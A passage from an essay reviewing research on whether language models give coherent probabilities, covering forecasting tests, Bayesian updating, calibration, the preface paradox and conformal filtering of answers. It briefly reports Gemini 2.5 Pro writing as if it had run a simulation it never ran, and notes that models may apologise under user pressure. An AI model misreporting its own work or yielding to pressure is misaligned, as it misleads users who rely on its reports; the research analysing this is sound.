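GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer in all five attempts at a question 95 per cent of the time, so its incoherence was not mainly due to random variation. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in a single prompt, its average profit fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding produces. The model could answer coherently when asked the questions together, but did not when asked them one at a time.

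Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about politics, markets and other current events. They adapted the questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. In ten scenarios, they asked for the probability of an event and of its negation. In another ten, they asked about six versions of an event, each harder to satisfy than the last, so their probabilities should never rise. In the remaining ten, they tested whether two wordings of the same question received the same probability.

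When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 per cent chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of controlling at least 70 per cent of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule more than half the time. When they asked the related questions one after another in the same chat, the rate of violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma.

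The violation rates for separate chats are probably too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, as a violation, and did not measure how much a model's answer varied when they repeated a question. Some of their pairs are also not quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen may have been coherent when it gave 70 per cent to courts blocking restrictions on postal ballots and 60 per cent to courts striking them down. The probabilities that Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla and that he will still be in post need not sum to 1, because he could resign. The answers about Taiwan and Donbas cannot be explained this way.

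The low rates of incoherence within one chat don't show that a model has a settled credence that it brings to every chat. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.35 only has to subtract it from 1 to give a coherent probability for the negation. If it gave 0.35 and 0.65 in one chat, and 0.12 and 0.88 in another, it would be coherent within each, but a bettor could still buy a bet that pays $1 for 12 cents in one chat and sell it back for 35 cents in the other.

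It is debatable whether a model's answers in separate chats should have to agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, think they should. They compare the model to a person who is asked in one conversation whether it will rain, and in another whether it will rain and be cold. The rules of probability still apply to that person's answers across the two conversations. A critic could answer that a model's chats, unlike a person's conversations, may not belong to a single believer. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the dispute by treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs. Either way, conflicting answers matter to the people who rely on them, because two colleagues who asked the same model about Taiwan could make incompatible plans.

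### Why the same claim gets different credences

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that training on text produces some of these gaps. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Anyone betting at these probabilities could buy a dollar bet on the claim for 30 cents, sell one for 70 cents and gain 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

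Each prediction is correct as a forecast about text, because formal writing is evidence that the first author wrote it. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that a user's choice of a formal or informal style is no evidence about the claim itself. He proves that a perfect predictor of such text has this gap. He concludes that more text or a larger model would not close it, because training to predict text never compares a model's answers to the same question in two contexts. The proof covers only this kind of training, and chatbots usually go through further training, which may narrow or widen the gap.

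Dragonevskiy also measured the profit a bettor could guarantee against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Within one question format, the models' credences were close to coherent. When he compared different formats, or a claim with its negation, he found profits of up to 0.15 per dollar staked. If the bettor splits the dollar between two formats, a profit of 0.15 means the model's credences in the same claim differ by 0.30. The worst results came from the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts it was unsure of.

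Li, He and Li (2026) examined the effect of wording in more detail in *Beyond Calibration*. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run with its reasoning mode off. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, so that a program can act on them directly.

The researchers used 160 short texts, and exactly one of three labels applied to each. For 100 texts, the labels described whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were questions from medical research, and the labels described whether the evidence supported a yes, supported a no or was inconclusive. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked once which of the three applied, and they sent all ten questions about a text separately.

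They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by comparing how likely "yes" and "no" were as its next word and by asking it to state a probability. They used the second method only for each label and its negation.

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for a label and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs (of 480) with both the label and its negation below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
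| Pairs (of 480) with both above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers about the same label | 0.09 | 0.13 | not asked |

Qwen's incoherence depends partly on how researchers read its credences, and the two methods give errors in opposite directions. Its next-word probabilities averaged 0.11 for the claim that one sentence entailed the other and 0.42 for the claim that it did not, so it seemed to doubt both. When it stated probabilities, it leaned towards accepting both a claim and its negation.

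Jev was more coherent than Qwen, but not fully coherent. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. Its two answers were identical only 39 per cent of the time, though they differed by 0.012 on average. If any difference counted as a violation, as in the study by Filbry and colleagues, Jev would break the rules 61 per cent of the time just by answering the same question twice. Li and colleagues estimated that this random variation would make Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation add up to about 0.013 more or less than 1, a fifth of the gap they observed.

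Exactly one of three labels applies to each text, so coherent credences in the three must average one third. Jev's averaged 0.380, an excess of 0.047. This excess accounts for most of the remaining error when Jev judges a label and its negation. It also adds up across the three labels, so their credences total 1.14 instead of 1. With the same excess on each ticket in a twenty-ticket lottery, Jev would give each ticket about a 0.1 chance of winning, as the woman did, and its beliefs would be consistent only because its credences were incoherent.

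When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions in one request, its average gap stayed at 0.064. Asking the questions together did help GPT-OSS-120B and the chatbots that Filbry and colleagues tested, perhaps because they could take their earlier answers into account. Jev's design is not public, so it is hard to say whether it works differently.

### Learning from evidence

Coherence also affects how credences should change with new information. Under Bayes' rule, a person should revise her credence in each possibility according to how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models follow this rule within a single conversation.

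One of their tests was a game of Twenty Questions about animals. They asked a model how likely each answer was for each animal, combined these judgements by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the credences the model gave after seeing all the answers so far. A model could pass with mistaken ideas about animals, as long as its credences fitted them. Five open-weight models strayed far from the rule after only a few questions when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning brought all three of the models that supported it closer, and Gemma 4 31B followed the rule fairly well for up to ten questions.

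In a second game, a model had to identify an invented protein from simulated measurements, and the rules fixed the correct credences. One example began with four equally likely proteins, and a single measurement had ruled out two of them. The other two should have had probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, which ranked the right protein first but gave it far too low a probability. With reasoning, it gave the correct numbers.

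A harder version of the game required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one but could not run it. It wrote as if it had, and gave a credence of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266. Its four credences summed to 1 both times, so checking whether they added up would not have caught the error, although a bettor who knew the rules could have profited from it on average.

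### Coherent but badly calibrated

Calibration is the usual test of a language model's confidence, and Matta and colleagues argue that it can't replace coherence. A model that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. But if it answers the same question with "1912" on one occasion and "1913" on another, it gives 0.7 to each of two years that can't both be right.

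Coherent credences can also be useless. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent, and whose credences are perfectly coherent and almost certainly useless. Dragonevskiy found something like this in a real model. At 7 billion parameters, near-zero incoherence went together with near-maximal confidence on most items, and he concludes that some of the apparent coherence was misplaced certainty. Certainty makes coherence easy, because credences of 1 in a claim and 0 in its negation sum to 1 whether or not the claim is true. Jev's errors on a label and its negation were also much smaller where it was confident, averaging 0.018 for its most confident answers and 0.142 for its least confident. A fair comparison therefore has to match models for confidence. When Li and colleagues did this, Jev was still more coherent,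 with a gap of 0.028 compared with 0.257 for Qwen's next-word probabilities.

Matta and colleagues compared three measures of how confident a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model was in its answers to 1,500 factual questions. The model answered each question sixteen times. The first measure was the probability the model stated when asked how likely an answer was to be correct. The second was the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was true or false. The third was how many of the sixteen answers agreed.

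When the model judged its own answers, it was almost certain of nearly all of them, and it was often wrong. Its typical calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.78 for the stated probabilities and 0.70 for the true-or-false method, compared with 0.25 for agreement among the sixteen answers. The true-or-false probabilities were also highly incoherent. When the model gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, their probabilities should have summed to 1, but they missed that total by 4.1 on average, about as much as if the model were sure of five incompatible answers.

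The same certainty made the model look coherent on two-step questions, such as who is mayor of the city where a certain chemist was born. Answering the whole question correctly seems to require getting the second step right, so a model should be at least as confident about the second step, once given the answer to the first, as about the whole question. The model's stated probabilities broke this rule on only 4.9 per cent of questions, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 1. When Matta and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among answers, the model broke the rule on 31 per cent.

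That 31 per cent probably includes some reasonable changes of mind. Suppose a model is sure that the chemist was born in Lyon and knows who the mayor of Lyon is. It will give the same answer every time it is asked for the mayor of her birthplace. If the researchers tell it that she was actually born in Limoges and ask for the mayor there, it may be much less confident, as a person reasonably would be. The drop is incoherent only if the model had the birthplace right all along, but Matta and colleagues count it as a violation in either case. Their method also assumes that the share of answers that agree matches the model's credence, which they acknowledge is a substantive assumption.

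### Size, reasoning and the newest models

Larger or newer models are not reliably more coherent. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS-120B did better than several more capable models released later. Dragonevskiy's largest model produced his worst results. Matta and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence changed between paraphrases of the same question. In the Llama family, this change rose from 0.25 at 1 billion parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion. But the test covered only 35 facts, and the paper elsewhere describes smaller models as more sensitive to rewording.

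Reasoning seems to make models more coherent within a single context. Besides the results on Bayes' rule, Matta and colleagues tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On two-step questions, the gap between the model's confidence in the whole question and the product of its confidence in the steps fell from 0.244 to 0.144. The variation in its confidence between paraphrases barely changed, falling from 0.498 to 0.488. This fits the forecasting tests, where the models could relate answers they produced together but often gave conflicting answers to separate questions.

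Of these five studies, only Andrews and Sarkar's covers models near the current frontier. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others, and these four all gave incoherent forecasts in the basic test. The best-known model Filbry and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's credences in a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, but this is the easiest rule to follow. None of the five studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

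The evidence is narrow even for the frontier models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. It comes from fourteen questions about the next day's return on a single stock, each asked in a separate session. They tried stray remarks, linked events and a single prompt for all the questions only on GPT-OSS-120B, so it is unknown whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would become as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B did when it answered all the questions at once.

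## Which inconsistencies in model answers could be of the preface kind?

Both sides in the dispute over the preface paradox want credences to be coherent, so neither would excuse a chatbot that gives a 35 per cent chance to a blockade of Taiwan and an 88 per cent chance to no blockade. But many philosophers think Makinson's author is right to affirm, without attaching probabilities, statements that cannot all be true. Whether a model's conflicting flat answers resemble his depends first on how many answers it takes to produce the conflict, since *n* claims that cannot all be true cannot all have a probability above 1 − 1/*n*.

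### Sorting conflicts by size

The table applies this limit to the kinds of conflict that researchers look for in model answers, and to Makinson's own case.

| What the model affirms | Claims in the conflict | Highest threshold that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 2 | 1/2 |
| Opposite answers to two phrasings of one question | 2 | 1/2 |
| *p*, "if *p* then *q*", and "not *q*" | 3 | 2/3 |
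| A came before B, B before C, and C before A | 3 | 2/3 |
| Three claims, and the denial of their conjunction | 4 | 3/4 |
| A long answer of *n* claims, and the admission that at least one is wrong | *n* + 1 | *n*/(*n* + 1) |

The last two rows differ only in the number of claims, because denying the conjunction of three claims is the same as saying that at least one of them is wrong. At any threshold *t* above 3/4, only the inconsistency in the last row can be rational under the Lockean thesis, and only if the answer contains at least *t*/(1 − *t*) claims. That means at least four claims at a threshold of 0.8, nine at 0.9 and nineteen at 0.95.

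The limit for the third row is generous because it assumes that "if *p* then *q*" rules out only the case where *p* is true and *q* is false. People often mean something stronger, that *q* is probable given *p*. If a model has credence *t* in *p* and credence *t* in *q* given *p*, its credence in *q* is at least *t*². To affirm "not *q*" as well, it needs a credence in *q* of at most 1 − *t*. Both are possible only if *t*² ≤ 1 − *t*, so *t* can be at most about 0.618.

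Whether an inconsistency could be of the preface kind depends on how many claims produce it, not on how long the reply is. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes models that state an amount first and explain it afterwards. In some replies the explanation arrives at a different amount, usually without acknowledging the change. The explanation may run to twenty steps, but the conflict is between two totals, and no threshold above one half allows it. If a model instead accepted thirty premises one by one and then rejected a conclusion that needed all thirty, the conflict would involve 31 claims, and a threshold of up to 30/31 would allow it.

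### How often models produce short conflicts

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's verdicts on related claims fit together. GPT-4o was consistent on 91 per cent of pairs of a claim and its supposed negation, and on 98 per cent when the prompt included instructions. It was consistent on 95 per cent of conjunctions but only 64 per cent of syllogisms, in which two premises lead to a conclusion. The older Llama 2 models did worse.

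The 9 per cent failure rate on pairs probably overstates how often models contradict themselves. The researchers made each "negation" by swapping the object of the claim, which might turn "Ana was born in Lisbon" into "Ana was born in Porto". They counted a model as inconsistent if it gave the same answer to both. Accepting both would be a contradiction, but rejecting both would not, since Ana could have been born in Faro.

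The syllogism figure is weaker evidence of a defect, even though it looks much worse. A fact-checker that must answer "true" or "false" should answer "true" whenever its credence is above one half. If it gives each of two independent premises a credence of 0.6, it should answer "true" to both, yet it may give their conclusion a credence as low as 0.36 and answer "false". If its credence in each premise were 0.9, the same answers would be a mistake, because the conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.8. A failed syllogism is therefore little evidence of a defect unless researchers know how confident the model was in the premises. Accepting two contradictory claims is a mistake even for a model that has to guess, because they cannot both have a probability above one half.

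*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested pairs in another way, by negating a question and checking whether the answer changed. Both open and commercial models struggled. When a model did change its answer, the new one belonged to the same category as the old one in 87 to 98 per cent of cases, so it was usually the right kind of answer. But models also tended to fall back on one default answer under negation. A model whose default planet is Jupiter, for example, may give that answer both when asked for the largest planet and when asked for one that is not the largest. Models changed their answers substantially less often when the negated question ruled out their default answer.

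Answers about order can conflict in threes, as when a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models which of two items came first, for every pair in lists of twenty dated items. They then counted how many of the 190 answers they would have to reverse to get a consistent order. GPT-4o needed 26 reversals and DeepSeek-R1 needed 18 for the list labelled "ancient", but each needed two for a list of recent items. Most of the smaller models did far worse, and one needed 84 per cent of the possible reversals on the ancient list. These counts are upper limits, because the smallest number of reversals is hard to compute and the researchers used an approximation.

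Inconsistent answers about order could in principle form a long circle, such as ten events, each placed before the next and the last before the first. A threshold of 0.9 allows those ten claims together. But Lin and colleagues asked about every pair of events, so any long circle comes with a short one. Take a circle of four or more events that begins with A, B and C. The model also answered whether A came before C. If it answered yes, leaving out B gives a circle one step shorter. If it answered that C came before A, then A, B and C form a circle of three. Repeating this step always ends in a circle of two or three.

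A threshold of one half could still allow such a circle, because its three claims can each have a probability of up to 2/3. But few people would arrive at one just by being unsure of the dates. If a model had one best guess for each date and compared the guesses, it would sometimes put events in the wrong order, but never in a circle.

There is also evidence about what unstable answers indicate. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared models' answers with and without a neutral sentence before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. For each question, they drew thirty answers with such additions and thirty without from each of sixteen models, then scored how far the two sets differed. They also ran a smaller study on ten more models.

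Answers that shifted less were more often correct. On a set of short factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a better stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82 per cent of the time. Agreement among repeated answers to the unaltered question did almost as well, at 79 per cent, while the model's stated confidence did no better than chance. For questions on high-school statistics, the stability score reached only 60 per cent, partly because models often gave the same wrong answer in every context.

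Wu and colleagues measured how far answers shift and did not count contradictions, so their work gives no rate to compare with GPT-4o's 9 per cent. It is still relevant to whether the contradictions are reasonable. In the preface case, the author has checked each claim and still believes it when he admits that the book contains an error. A model that changes its answer because of an irrelevant remark probably had weak grounds for either answer, so its conflicting answers are more like guesses at a birth year than the claims in a well-researched book.

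### The long answer as a book

A language model that writes a long biography or report is in much the same position as Makinson's author. It makes many claims, most of them probably right, and a user can ask whether any are wrong. Its reply is inconsistent with those claims only if it asserts that there is an error. The notice often printed below the chat window, that a chatbot can make mistakes, is compatible with every claim in the answer. Sharon Ryan thought an author was entitled to say only that mistakes are possible. An apology that follows a user's complaint is also poor evidence of a preface-type inconsistency, because the model may be giving way to pressure.

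How long the answer has to be depends on how accurate each claim is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how fourteen models respond when users disagree with them, includes a check of their first answers to 70 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 95.5 per cent of the 980 answers correct, GPT-5.6 judged 96.6 per cent correct, and a hand check of fifty answers gave similar results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found an average accuracy of 88.1 per cent on questions about recent news. Gemini 3 Flash made about one mistake in 22 questions and GPT-5 about one in seven.

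Suppose a model's credence in each claim matches these rates and its errors are independent. The next table gives the number of claims the model must make before it can also believe that at least one is wrong.

| Credence in each claim | Claims needed at a threshold of 0.85 | Claims needed at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 189 | 299 |
| 0.96 | 47 | 74 |
| 0.955 (one error in 22) | 41 | 65 |
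| 0.857 (one error in 7) | 13 | It should not affirm the claims |

A more accurate model has to make more claims before it can reasonably add that at least one of them is wrong. A less accurate model reaches that point sooner, but each of its claims must also meet the threshold. If one in seven of its claims is wrong, a model with a threshold of 0.95 shouldn't make them, and its long answer would be unreasonable with or without the admission.

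All these figures come from single questions, and models seem to do worse when they have to supply many facts at once. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to the same factual questions asked separately and together. Most models were right 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and nearly all did better on the single questions. In long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent for the first fact requested to 30.1 per cent for the fifth. The test used open models and hard questions, and newer models would probably score higher. None of these studies measures the accuracy of individual claims in long answers from the leading models of 2026.

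The same study found that errors in a long answer tend to follow errors, and correct claims tend to follow correct ones. For example, an early mistake about someone's profession might lead a model to invent an employer, a prize and a book. Because errors cluster in this way, an answer of a given length is more likely to contain none than if errors were independent. The table above therefore underestimates how many claims a model must make before it should expect a mistake, as it would for an author who relies on a few archives.

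*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that about 30 per cent of GPT-4's answers on FActScore, a test that asks for short biographies, contained no errors. If each biography made thirty claims and the errors were independent, about 96 per cent of the claims would be correct. GPT-4 could then have believed that a given biography contained an error only if its threshold for belief was 0.7 or below. At a threshold of 0.95, it could have affirmed every claim, but should have neither believed nor denied that they were all true.

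A model resembles Makinson's author only if it also judges the whole answer less likely to be right than each of its parts, and there is little evidence that models do this reliably. When Matta and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its answers, it was often more confident of a whole two-step answer than of the second step alone. Its confidence in the whole also differed by 0.257 on average from the product of its confidence in the two steps. When the model stated its confidence instead, the difference was only 0.060, because it rated everything as nearly certain.

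Makinson's defence does not cover a model that admits an error after stating near-certainty of this kind. The probability that an answer contains an error cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false. If a model states a credence of 0.999 in each of fifty claims, those probabilities sum to 0.05, so it cannot coherently be more than 5 per cent confident that at least one claim is wrong. If it then says that the answer contains an error, either its stated credences or that admission is at fault.

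### Deleting claims until the rest are probably all true

Some researchers avoid the preface problem by shortening the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's method splits an answer into separate claims, has GPT-4 score how certain each one is, and deletes those that score below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses already marked examples to provide a guarantee about new ones.

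Suppose there are 99 marked questions and the target is 90 per cent. For each question, the researchers find the lowest cutoff at which all the surviving claims are correct and stay correct at every higher cutoff. They rank the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 90th. If the new question comes from the same source as the marked ones, its own safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the hundred places in the ranking. So there is at least a 90 in 100 chance that it is no higher than the chosen cutoff, in which case every claim left in the new answer is correct. The guarantee holds even if the certainty scores are poor, but the method then deletes more claims.

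The treatment raised the proportion of GPT-4's biographies without errors from 30 to 80 per cent. It also raised the proportion of correct answers from 78 to 93 per cent on a set of everyday questions and from 75 to 95 per cent on mathematics problems. Mohri and Hashimoto report that the answers kept most of their claims.

In effect, the method applies the threshold to the conjunction of all the claims rather than to each one. A reader can therefore use any of the surviving claims together as premises without recalculating the risk, as defenders of consistency wanted to do with outright beliefs.

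The author with 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, could keep only five of them if their conjunction had to reach 0.95, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951 and 0.99⁶ is about 0.941. If she lost 19 points for each false belief and gained 1 for each true one, her expected score would fall from 240 points to 4. She would lose less if her claims varied in difficulty. With 100 claims at 0.9999 and 200 at 0.99, she could keep all the easy ones and four of the others. This may be why GPT-4's answers kept most of their claims, since a biography mixes well-known facts with obscure ones.

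The guarantee is also an average over questions. A filter could be right 90 per cent of the time overall while doing much better on famous people than on obscure ones. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Cherian and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that reliability varies by topic and that aggressive filtering makes answers less useful. An empty answer contains no errors, so the method counts it as correct. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a filter can meet its target while keeping too few claims to be of practical use.

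Deleting claims is particularly damaging when they depend on one another. In a proof, removing the third step can leave the fourth without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that this requires complicated graphs of which claims depend on which, and that the alternative, having a language model smooth over the gaps, may introduce new false claims.

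Emmenegger and colleagues leave answers intact and choose among them. Another model scores how likely each claim is to be correct if all the earlier ones are, and their method accepts an answer only if the product of its scores reaches a cutoff. If the scores were accurate, this product would be the probability that the whole answer is right. Because the scores are not accurate, Emmenegger and colleagues again use marked examples to set the cutoff. They also add a small chance of declining to answer, so that the method always has a safe response to return. On biographies and mathematics problems, they report the same guarantees as deletion gives, with more useful answers.

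This repairs the damage to each answer, but it still favours short ones. No score is greater than 1, so adding a claim can never raise the product. An answer with 74 claims scored 0.96 each has a product just below 0.05, so it would fail a cutoff of 0.9 even though every claim is worth making on its own.

Neither method removes the preface-type inconsistency; both move it from the single answer to the collection of answers. If 90 per cent of filtered answers are free of errors, someone who reads a hundred of them should expect about ten to contain an error. She can trust each answer and still have excellent reason to believe that at least one is wrong. To remove this inconsistency, the researchers would have to apply the cutoff to all hundred answers together, which would leave very little text.

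### Testing a set of answers

No published experiment appears to have put a preface or lottery case to a language model, and the nearest is the test of Moore's paradox by Zheng and colleagues. A test for preface-like inconsistency could combine methods that already exist:

1. Tell the model to answer only if its confidence is at least *t*, and allow it to say "I don't know".
2. Ask a long list of questions in one conversation, then ask whether at least one of the answers is wrong.
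3. Work out the logical relations between the answers and find the highest threshold at which they are representable, meaning that some probability function gives each of them at least that much.
4. Obtain the model's credence in each answer and in the admission, and check that it affirmed what met the threshold and nothing else.
5. Repeat all this with different phrasings and with lists of different lengths.

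If the answers fail at step 3, no credences could justify them, whatever the later steps show. If they pass, they have the right logical form, but the model might still have affirmed them for bad reasons, which step 4 checks for.

The wording in step 2 should be flat, without "probably", because a model may not be using that word consistently when it writes that its answer "probably" contains a mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with probability words and found accuracies from 20.2 to 81.8 per cent. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, only nine models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57.

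In an invented example, a model gets sixty questions about the history of a small port and answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9. It says "I don't know" to ten.

| Invented answers | Credence in each | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 claims | 0.96 | Affirmed |
| 9 claims | 0.92 | Affirmed |
| 1 claim | 0.85 | Affirmed |
| "At least one of these fifty claims is wrong" | 0.93 | Affirmed |

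No smaller group of the 51 statements is inconsistent, so some probability function gives every one of them a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98. The set therefore passes the test at a threshold of 0.9. The model made one mistake, which was to affirm a claim at a credence of 0.85, against its instructions.

The model's credence of 0.93 in the admission is reasonable. The probability of at least one error is at least 0.15, the largest single doubt. It is also at most the sum of the doubts, but that sum is 2.47, which sets no limit because it exceeds 1. If the errors are independent, the probability is about 0.92. Without the claim at 0.85, the probability of an error among the other 49 would still be about 0.91, so the model could withdraw that claim and keep its admission. Apart from that one overconfident answer, the model is in the same position as Makinson's author.

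If three of the forty claims are changed so that the lighthouse is older than the chapel, the chapel is older than the town hall, and the town hall is older than the lighthouse, the highest threshold at which the answers are representable falls from 0.98 to 2/3, and the answers fail. The credences fail too. At most two of the three claims can be true, so their credences must sum to no more than 2, but they sum to 2.88. The admission is now certain to be true, since at least one of the three claims must be false. A long answer with a short contradiction can therefore look like a preface, so a tester has to remove the short conflicts before asking whether the admission fits the rest.

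The model's answers will sometimes change by chance when its confidence is close to the threshold. Suppose its confidence in a claim varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.03. A claim with an average confidence of 0.92 will then fall below 0.9 on about a quarter of attempts, and one with an average of 0.96 on about one in forty. Of the 49 claims the model was entitled to affirm, about three will change to "I don't know" on a typical repetition. A tester who counted these changes as inconsistencies would wrongly fault a model that was behaving well.

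But chance variation of this size cannot turn "yes" into "no". To affirm the negation of a claim, the model would need a credence of 0.1 or less in the claim, which is nearly thirty standard deviations away for a claim at 0.96. If a test allows silence, an answer that reverses when the question is rephrased is therefore good evidence that the two phrasings produced different credences. If the test allows only "yes" or "no", the answer can reverse by chance when the credence is near 0.5. Testers also need to repeat each question, because the model would affirm the claim at 0.85 by chance about once in twenty attempts. A single affirmation could be an accident, but eighteen in twenty attempts would be a fault.

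Step 4 is the weakest part of the test because it depends on how the tester measures credence. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and agreement among repeated answers may reflect the randomness of the program that picks the words. Using both measures and trusting only the verdicts on which they agree would reduce the risk of a wrong verdict but not remove it.

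Varying the length of the list gives some evidence even without an exact credence for each claim. If a model's credence in each claim is about 0.96, the probability of at least one error is about 0.34 for ten independent claims and reaches 0.9 at 57. The model should therefore decline to say that a ten-claim answer contains a mistake, but be willing to say so of an answer with sixty or more claims. If it says so at every length, it has probably learned to do so as a polite formula. If it never says so, it is not accounting for how the chance of error grows with the number of claims.

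## Should models be held to consistency, or only to coherent credences?

A model that admits it probably made a mistake in a list of sixty answers, but not in a list of ten, behaves like the author in Makinson's preface paradox. Its answers are still inconsistent, and whether a developer should correct them depends on which standards apply to language models. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models should have both consistent beliefs and coherent credences.

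### Does aiming at truth require consistency?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the rules of rationality apply to language models, and their answer depends on how the model was trained. These rules apply to people, so a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not breaks one. They don't apply to toasters, so a toaster breaks no rule of rationality even though it isn't rational.

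A requirement to be consistent may no more apply to a model trained only to predict text than to a toaster. The model has learned from many authors who contradict one another, and an accurate copy of inconsistent text will be inconsistent too. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. But Hofweber and colleagues think that later training for truthful answers can turn a chatbot's internal states into beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so they conclude that such a chatbot ought to be consistent. Their argument that credences should be coherent relies on Joyce's proof that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate.

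Their argument about outright beliefs takes up one paragraph and does not consider the preface paradox. They are right that an inconsistent set must contain a false belief. But this gives a believer who aims at truth a reason to change her beliefs only if some change would bring them closer to the truth. If she believes both a claim and its negation, there is such a change. At least one of the two beliefs has a probability of one half or less, so if a false belief is worse than a true one is good, she expects to do better by dropping it.

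The author with 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, cannot make such a change. Dropping her admission of error would make her beliefs consistent, but her claims would still contain three mistakes on average, and she would lose a belief that has a 0.95 probability of being true. So if she aims at truth, she should keep the inconsistent set, unless she thinks a false belief is more than about nineteen times as bad as a true one is good.

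A perfect set of beliefs would be consistent, but making an imperfect set consistent does not always bring it closer to perfection. For example, a perfect book would not need a note warning readers about mistakes, but removing the note from a flawed book does not correct its mistakes.

Hofweber and colleagues could have used an accuracy argument for outright beliefs as well as for credences. Easwaran's version rules out any set of beliefs that is less accurate than some alternative in some cases and more accurate in none. It forbids believing both a claim and its negation, but allows the inconsistent beliefs in the preface paradox. Hofweber and colleagues' example of a broken rule, about Paris and France, is also a contradictory pair. Their premises therefore support coherent credences and a ban on contradictory pairs, but not consistency in general.

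Defenders of a consistency requirement could reply that it holds in its own right, independent of truth. Philosophers disagree about whether the rules of coherence are independent or follow from the duty to respond to evidence. But if consistency is an independent requirement, rewarding chatbots for truthful answers no longer explains why it applies to them.

It is also hard to test whether such a rule has any effect on a model. A chatbot that gives inconsistent answers may have failed to be truthful or succeeded in imitating inconsistent text. To separate these possibilities, Peter Hase and others, including Hofweber, trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities tracked the amount of inconsistency in the text, and they take this as evidence that rational norms have some effect. But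 the probabilities of a program that only predicted text would also track that inconsistency.

Developers can choose a standard without first settling whether a model has a duty to be rational. A publisher can require consistent spelling without thinking that a manuscript has such a duty, and a developer can likewise require whatever kind of consistency helps the people who use a model's answers.

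### Four standards

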